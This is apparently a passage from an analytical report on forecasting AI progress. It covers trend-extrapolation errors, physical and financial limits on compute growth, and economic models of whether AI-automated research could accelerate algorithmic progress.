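The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that one year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. If AI shocks were equally persistent, the ten-year range in the example would widen from a factor of 21 to a factor of about 74 in either direction.

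Using more past data reduced the errors, up to 16 years, the longest history tested in detail. This would be expected if each technology's average rate stays fairly stable. Cost trends sometimes changed, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

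These results are encouraging for trend extrapolation, but there are reasons to be cautious about applying them to AI. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster can't know in advance which trends will last, so the test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is. Most of the remaining technologies were chemicals whose costs fell by less than 15 per cent a year. Even for DNA sequencing, which improved fastest, the cost fell by a factor of only 2.3 a year.

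Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. On the same scale as the example, s was about 0.07 OOM for solar panels, 0.10 for transistors, 0.17 for computer memory and 0.36 for DNA sequencing, so the assumed 0.2 falls within the range for fast technologies. Extending Farmer and Lafond's two fitted relationships to something that improves 10× a year gives about 0.4 or 0.8 OOM. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond their data, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that 0.2 could be too low. If s were 0.4, the ten-year range would be about 440× either way.

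A time trend can also fit well without time driving progress. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares time trends with Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. When production grows steadily, the two methods make similar predictions, so past data barely distinguish them. AI forecasters have a similar difficulty with capability and compute, because both have grown fairly steadily. The paper also finds that irregular growth in production makes Wright's law easier to estimate. Forecasters might therefore learn more about how capability depends on compute from a few years of uneven compute growth than from another few years on trend.

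### Whether to report the mean or the median

Errors that are symmetric on a logarithmic scale are very lopsided on an ordinary one. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 5× or 20× a year for the next decade. Total growth is then either about 10 million× or about 10 trillion×, with a mean of about 5 trillion×. Almost all of that mean comes from the fast case, even though the slow case is just as likely. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10 billion×, about 500 times lower than the mean.

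For normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale, the relationship is:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. In the earlier example, the standard deviation after ten years is 1.03 OOM, or 2.38 in natural logarithms, so the mean is e^2.83, or about 17 times the median. A forecaster with median growth of 10× a year could truthfully report a median of 10 billion× or an expected value of 170 billion×. The chance of reaching the higher number is only about 12 per cent. After two years, the mean is just 1.3 times the median, so the choice matters much less.

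The mean is also far more sensitive to assumptions about volatility. If s were 0.4 OOM instead of 0.2, the median would stay the same, but the ten-year mean would rise from 17 to about 80,000 times the median. If the forecaster estimates s and uses the t distribution, the mean is infinite, because the probability of extremely high outcomes falls too slowly. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median partly because it requires no estimate of the variance and is more robust.

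The median, with an 80% or 90% range, is therefore a better summary than the mean for most long forecasts of compute. The mean is useful for estimating the average of a cost or benefit that rises in proportion to compute, but it should be reported with the assumed volatility and the probability that compute will exceed the mean.

The choice between mean and median hardly matters for dates. In the same example, with median growth of 10× a year, the mean and median times to reach a million-fold gain are both close to six years, and the 80% range is roughly 5.2 to 7.0 years.

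## Limits that lower the growth rate

### Spending

The DeepMind report's ten-year figures assume that investment in hardware keeps growing 2.5× a year. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). If their spending grew 2.5× a year, it would reach $4.5 trillion in 2028, $28 trillion in 2030 and $177 trillion in 2032, which is more than the world's current annual output of roughly $120 trillion.

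Their planned spending for 2026 is up 77 per cent, or 1.77×. Growth at that rate would only delay the crossing to about the ninth year.

Financing will probably slow the growth much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, use savings or find outside investors. Some of the extra spending also covers higher prices instead of adding computing power. Techzine's *Quarterly results* gives Microsoft's 2026 budget as $190 billion, and the company's finance chief attributed $25 billion of it, about an eighth, to higher memory prices.

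AI developers' compute can grow faster than the chip industry's output for a while if they take a larger share of that output. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But if their compute grew 5× a year while the world's grew 2.5×, their share would double each year and reach 100 per cent in about two years.

### Training time

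Longer runs, the source of about a third of past growth in training compute, eventually pay less than waiting for better chips and methods. Suppose the model has to be ready by a fixed date, and hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r. A run of length L that ends on that date then has effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

This is largest when L = 1/r. With algorithmic efficiency growing 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35×, r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

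Epoch AI expects the trend towards longer runs to reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites.

The limit on run length is tighter if algorithms improve faster. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the best length for a training run is only 4.6 months, and the trend in run length would have passed that around the middle of 2025. A forecaster who assumes faster efficiency growth should therefore expect less growth from longer runs.

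### Power and chips

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each physical input would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
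| Text, images, video and audio | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | — | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits the size of a training run because a model learns from batches of data in sequence, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips the developer has. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030.

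The largest known training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so by that conclusion training compute could grow another 400-fold. It would reach that level by spring 2029 if it grew 5× a year from July 2025, and by late 2029 if it grew 4× a year.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that training drew about 19 megawatts for GPT-4 and 110 for Grok 3.

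Supplying 6 gigawatts to one run looks feasible, but current growth in chip sales may be hard to sustain. The computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5× a year, while energy efficiency has historically improved only 1.28× a year. The power needed for each year's new chips therefore almost doubles annually (2.5 ÷ 1.28 = 1.95). Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that AI power capacity in the United States would grow only 47 per cent a year, from about 3 gigawatts to 30 by 2030. Either power companies have to expand much faster than that, or sales growth has to slow.

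Power shortages have not stopped the expansion so far. Worldwide, AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI put demand at tens of gigawatts. Money is also unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Epoch AI expected power infrastructure to cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips by 2030. Delays are harder to overcome. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but a US plant waits about five years on average for a grid connection, and new transmission lines take about ten.

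Epoch AI considered advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory the main constraints on chip production. It expected production to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. Memory remains scarce, and Techzine reports that Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027.

### Construction time

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that growth will slow even if investors remain willing to pay. Because returns are uncertain, investors are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next than to commit a thousand times today's spending at once. Each expansion takes longer than the last because it requires larger construction projects.

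| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

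As a rough rule, every tenfold increase in compute adds a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2× a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. Adding one year per tenfold increase would give a delay of only about two years, but Epoch AI's estimate is longer because it lets the delays accumulate.

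The size of the effect is uncertain. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. Investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for a product. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures did not yet show the slowdown. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing faster than the 2.2× assumed for OpenAI's stock of compute.

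Planned data centres give some idea of how fast computing capacity will grow over the next two years. Epoch AI finds that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. The largest known site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. Continuing the trend would give about 5 million by then, so the plans are only about three months behind it.

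Hyperion alone may not be enough to keep training compute growing 5× a year. At 40 per cent utilisation and 10¹⁵ operations a second per H100, it could perform about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.6 months. A run of that length ending in September 2028 would need about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP to match growth of 5× a year from Grok 4. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double Hyperion's total and close most of the gap.

### Text

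The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, while the largest known training datasets had about 15 trillion. How much compute this text can support depends on r, the number of training tokens per parameter. Since C ≈ 6ND and N = D/r:

C ≈ 6D²/r

The Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of compute. With D = 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens and r = 20 tokens per parameter, the largest training run is 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in about August 2028. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed growth of 4× a year and estimated that developers would run out of new text in about five years.

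Mixture-of-experts models could run out of data sooner. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, suggests that 240 tokens per active parameter may be best for a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than all of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Setting r = 240 in the formula lowers the limit for 500 trillion tokens to about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the 5× trend would reach in early 2027.

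These dates depend on how much text developers can use. The post cites evidence that they can repeat the same text about five times with little loss in performance. Because compute rises with the square of D, five times the data allows 25 times as much compute, or two more years of growth at 5× a year. Epoch AI's range for the stock of text is 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens. The low end makes the date about two years earlier, and the high end makes it about two years later.

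Developers can also generate training data with existing models. Epoch AI considers this plausible because checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a developer can generate many candidates and keep the good ones. In its rough calculation, generating enough data for a run takes about as much compute as the run itself. Doubling the compute needed would cause a single delay of only five months in a trend of 5× a year. But when Epoch AI made the estimate, nobody had shown that generated data works at scale for frontier pretraining. Training too heavily on generated text can make models worse, and imperfect checking may limit the quality of the data.

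Reinforcement learning is another way to avoid the shortage of text, because the model learns from its own attempts. But developers then need tasks with checkable answers, which are scarcer outside programming and mathematics.

### Why slower compute growth also slows algorithms

A forecaster might lower the compute factor for these reasons and leave algorithmic efficiency at 3× a year. Whitfill and colleagues argue that efficiency would slow too, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency:

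Y = F(A × C)

The second, from the economics of research, describes how efficiency improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and a positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. If E stayed constant, A would keep improving, but its growth rate would fall towards zero. Keeping that rate steady requires ever more experimental compute. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, with both rates measured as changes in the logarithm.

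If training and experimental compute grow together, this gives:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

γ is again the horizon's elasticity, about 0.454. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

For example, if compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3.5×, the horizon grows 3.7× a year. Suppose compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to 2.2× a year. A forecaster who left efficiency growth at 3.5× would predict that the horizon grows 2.5× a year. In the model, efficiency growth also falls, to 1.9×, so the horizon grows only 1.9× a year. Scale-dependent gains would also shrink, which would slow efficiency growth further.

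Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans as reported in September 2025. Under those plans, compute stays near its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Compared with the trend, AI would then reach 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks four years later, in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 per cent reliability seven years later.

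Later milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate in year s, a milestone expected in year n is late by:

delay = (n − s) × (1/f − 1)

If the growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone expected in 2029 would arrive in 2030, and one expected in 2033 would arrive in 2038. Diminishing returns make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grew, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability rose from two years to seven.

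The main dispute is whether experiments are the bottleneck. The model leaves out labour, which rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance they could. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

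Recent data also fit the forecasting model less well than the data used to build it. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2023 than before, while growth in newly sold computing power has slowed. A lag between buying chips and releasing AI models could explain part of this, but reasoning models probably also had an effect that the forecasting model leaves out. If horizons continue to double faster than every seven months, AI will pass more milestones before 2028 and the projected delays will shrink.

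The model's basic prediction is still plausible. In an earlier report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also expected that better hardware and algorithms would only partly make up for slower growth in computing power.

### Ceilings in place of a constant rate

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that training compute can grow another 10,000-fold before it runs into shortages of power and other inputs. They expect efficiency to improve 5.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as it has in the past, so four tenfold increases would bring a gain of about 1,000-fold. Effective training compute would then grow ten-million-fold over the decade, or about 5× a year, compared with over 10× now.

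Their tables give average rates for two cases without strong feedback from AI research. The second case covers the decade after AI research effort matches human research effort.

| Component | Current rate | Moderate case, next decade | Conservative case, decade after parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× | 2.5× | no growth |
| Training efficiency | 3× | 2× | 2.5× |
| Compute for running models | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2× |
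| AI research effort | at least 25× | at least 12× | about 5× |

An average growth rate can hide an abrupt change. If training compute grew 4.5× a year and stopped after a 10,000-fold increase, growth would last just over six years. The average over ten years would be 2.5× a year, though compute would not grow at that rate in any single year.

Training compute may have less room to grow than the 10,000-fold figure suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Epoch AI's 2024 analysis for that figure, and its limit of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Grok 4 has since been trained with 25 times GPT-4's compute, which leaves a factor of 400. But Epoch AI's limit applies to 2030, and new power plants and chip factories could raise it later.

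The conservative case is also less conservative about algorithms than the model by Whitfill and colleagues. In this case, training compute stops growing, but algorithmic efficiency still grows 2.5× a year, faster than in the moderate case. If λ/β is about 0.95, their estimate for OpenAI, and labour contributes nothing, experimental compute would have to grow about 2.6× a year to sustain that rate.

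### S-curves and hidden turning points

Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

x(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate, and t₀ the date when x reaches half of K. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − x/K), so it barely falls while x is a small fraction of the ceiling. The table shows a quantity that starts out growing 5× a year.

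| Years from the midpoint | Share of the ceiling | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.8% | 4.97× |
| −2 | 4% | 4.85× |
| −1 | 17% | 4.33× |
| 0 | 50% | 3× |
| 1 | 83% | 1.67× |
| 2 | 96% | 1.15× |

In this example, annual growth stays within Epoch AI's 4–6× interval for the largest language-model runs until the year that ends at the midpoint. At the midpoint, the quantity can only double again. The earlier decline from 4.97× to 4.33× would be very hard to detect because compute estimates can be wrong by a factor of three.

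Past data are even less useful for estimating the ceiling, K. A quantity at 1 per cent of its ceiling and another at 0.1 per cent grow at almost the same rate, although the second has room for ten times as much growth. Evidence about power plants, chip factories and text is therefore more useful for estimating K than a longer record of past growth.

Past technologies give some reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI compared the growth of AI training compute, about 4× a year, with the fastest periods for mobile phone adoption (2×), solar installation (1.5×) and genome sequencing (3.3×). Those periods lasted seven to nine years. AI has sustained a faster rate for longer, possibly because its growth combines several S-curves. Researchers first scaled up on chips they could easily rent, then bought their own, adopted lower-precision number formats and trained for longer.

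Overlapping S-curves can look exponential if each new one starts growing quickly as the previous one levels off. Suppose a new curve reaches its midpoint every two years, and each initially grows 25× a year and has a ceiling 25 times as high as the previous one's. Their total grows 25-fold every two years, or 5× a year on average, although yearly growth alternates between about 3.4× and 7.3×. If no new curve follows the latest one, growth drops to 1.9× in the year after its midpoint and to 1.04× in the next. Until that midpoint, the data would look almost the same whether or not another curve was coming.

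## Feedback from AI research that could raise the growth rate

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, which speeds up the work. With enough compute, this trend could lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, though Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the yearly growth factor depends on how efficient AI already is, and it could keep rising even if developers added no chips or staff.

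### The research equation

Tadepalli uses the same kind of research equation as Whitfill and colleagues, but with research effort R, such as the number of researchers, in place of experimental compute:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The derivative dA/dt is how fast A improves, and the constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress at any one time, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.

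Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With growth rates again measured in logarithms, steady progress requires λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A). Developers have so far met this condition by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many equally capable AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and the outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research:

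- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A and progress speeds up.
- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant.
- If r is below 1, progress slows, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

The returns to research effort are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the returns are above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling of effort comes sooner.

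Under these assumptions, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, or 2^(1/r − 1) times when λ = 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months. It uses r = 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns, and the two ends of its 95% interval, with r = 1 for comparison.

| Returns to research | Second doubling (months) | Third | Fourth | Total gain after ten years |
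|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 28 | 65 | 152 | 9× |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | about 1,000× |
| 1.07 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 | about 7,700× |
| 2.52 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 | infinite after 35 months |

At returns of 1.07, growth accelerates slowly, from 2× in the first year to 3.2× in the tenth. At 2.52, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 35 months. No real system can sustain this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, so the equation must fail before then. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions typically bend hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows at what point they would set in for AI research.

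The returns determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, the second doubling would take 18 months instead of 28 at returns of 0.45, and 9.7 months instead of 7.9 at returns of 2.52.

Automation could also cause a jump in speed without any lasting acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the initial speed-up and the returns to research as separate inputs. Suppose automation triples the pace, cutting the first doubling from 12 months to 4, but the returns to research are only 0.45. The second doubling then takes 9 months and the third 22, so after little more than a year progress is slower than it was before automation.

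### Estimating returns from past growth

The condition for steady growth also gives a way to measure the returns:

r = λ/β = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth at 0.92 a year in natural log units, or 2.5× a year. This is a weighted average of four published estimates, with half the weight on the fall in the cost of running models of a given quality. Research staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86 a year in the same units, or 2.4× a year. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth (0.92 ÷ 0.86) gives 1.07.

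Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, uses the same kind of ratio and gives a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli lists it beside three other studies. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision, Erdil and colleagues on computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on both language models and computer vision. The last column applies the formula with λ = 1.

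| Source | Field | Returns | Range | Second doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | — | 1–4 | 7 to 12 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 10.7 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13.8 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 8.7 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 10.4 months |
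| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 11.5 months |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill's result for language models is the clearest exception. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realize and needs experiments.

The measure of research effort affects the result as much as the efficiency estimate does. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that rate would raise Tadepalli's estimate of the returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. Including compute for experiments in research effort would instead lower the estimate from 1.07 to 0.8. Experiments take up a large part of research budgets, so leaving them out probably makes the returns look too high.

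### Two conditions instead of one

In the simple equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The alternative model divides AI research into tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. Gains in AI capability increase the share of tasks that AI can do, and gains in efficiency increase how much work each chip does on them.

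With fixed hardware and staff, progress accelerates only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace. Capability gains alone spread the same chips, and so the same total supply of AI labour, across more tasks.

The human tasks set a ceiling on research output even when AI labour is unlimited:

ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

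Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, automating half the tasks could raise output at most sixfold, and automating 90 per cent could raise it at most about 370-fold. Growth accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both this maximum output and the efficiency of AI labour.

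The efficiency returns are the 1.07 calculated above. To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. METR's records of how long people took on 96 tasks then give an estimate of how much work lies in tasks of each length. On the fitted curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The calculation is:

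capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The numerator is the product of the steepness of the curve, the share of horizon growth that comes from software, and the growth of the horizon. The denominator is 1 − σ times the growth of research staff. Before rounding, the result is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their ranges:

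| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability that progress will accelerate, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Learning its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Progress accelerated in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

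Eth and Davidson assume that AI has already automated all AI research, so they need only the condition on returns to software research. In Tadepalli's simulation, efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of draws, so adding the capability condition lowers the share with acceleration by only seven points. But the capability estimate is uncertain, because the steepness of the curve depends on the only 15 of the 96 tasks that took people longer than four hours. Fitting the curve to tasks of one hour or more instead would lower the capability returns to about 1.4.

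The model also represents superhuman ability at a task only as a gain in efficiency. An AI with much better judgement about which experiments to run might speed up research more than the model allows.

### Experiments still need chips

More efficient AI researchers don't have more chips to run their experiments on, and Tadepalli's model leaves experimental compute out. How much this matters depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. Forethought illustrates the objection with a standard formula for combining two inputs. With equal weights, it gives:

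pace = (½ × labour^(−0.2) + ½ × compute^(−0.2))^(−5)

Labour and compute both equal 1 today. If labour becomes unlimited and compute stays at 1, the labour term falls to zero and the pace is 2⁵, or 32 times today's. Forethought gives the limit as about 30. This limit would eventually stop the acceleration, but at 30 times today's pace, a year of today's progress would still take only 12 days.

The exponent of −0.2 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.83; the lower the elasticity, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. The data barely constrain this elasticity. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute. The other gave −0.10, which is statistically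 indistinguishable from zero and means extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

The difference arises because the second model accounts for the growing size of leading AI models when measuring experiments. If useful experiments have to grow with those models, a fixed amount of hardware can run fewer and fewer of them. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, hardware limits progress much less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that AI companies could test this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They recognize that this would be expensive, and propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

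Cunningham and colleagues also let hardware grow, through a loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if software feedback alone were too weak, but they expect it to work more slowly than software feedback.

### Research that many workers cannot share

The term R^λ allows for diminishing returns from adding researchers, but with enough of them, the equation still allows any amount of progress in a single day. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in sequence.

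AI research has similar constraints. Many steps in a training run must wait for earlier steps, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort developers can use at once. Better tools gradually raise this ceiling.

If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual result still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate, but not indefinitely. Returns above 1 would no longer guarantee a runaway acceleration on fixed inputs, though returns below 1 would still rule one out.

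Trammell also gives reasons the constraint may be loose. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training, so switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. AI could also get better at research without growing in number. Nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

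### Past gains that came from larger training runs

Returns estimated from past data may be too high for a world with fixed hardware, because some efficiency gains depend on scale and developers were enlarging their training runs throughout the period. The speedrun evidence, which holds a small model fixed, implied that efficiency grew about 1.6× a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1.6 by Tadepalli's figure of 0.86 for staff growth gives returns of only 0.55. With returns that low, the second doubling would take 21 months.

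Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² until developers can afford a larger run, even if AI researchers keep discovering better algorithms.

They reply that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning such runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the available scale. This is plausible, but no one has tested how much they would find.

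Tadepalli partly allows for scale dependence by giving one-sixth of the weight to an estimate of 0.09 a year for gains that do not depend on scale. Dropping that estimate would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26, if the other estimates kept their relative weights. Using it alone would lower them to about 0.1. Both choices seem too extreme, but they show how much the answer depends on this dispute.

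An acceleration could also be short if AI can improve only some parts of the work. If two necessary processes each use half of the training compute and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, total compute falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short acceleration a growth spurt. They also consider an acceleration confined to skills that help with AI research, which would raise efficiency quickly but do little for the wider economy.

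### What AI contributes to research today

Much of the evidence on AI's current contribution comes from AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Staff sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted them by the time spent on each, but Anthropic's own models rated how much Claude did. The company nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace.

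The two findings are compatible. If every research task is essential and none can make up for another, unlimited AI labour on 26 per cent of the work speeds up research by at most 1.35× (1 ÷ 0.74). With Tadepalli's baseline value of σ, the limit is 2.2×. Claude was working under human supervision, so the actual gain should be smaller.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. The comparison of decisions is probably more informative, because lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

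OpenAI's figures mostly measure its use of AI. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In a chart from a later OpenAI report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from close to zero in February to roughly $600 a day by late August. This is good evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but spending on agents can grow much faster than the research they help to produce.

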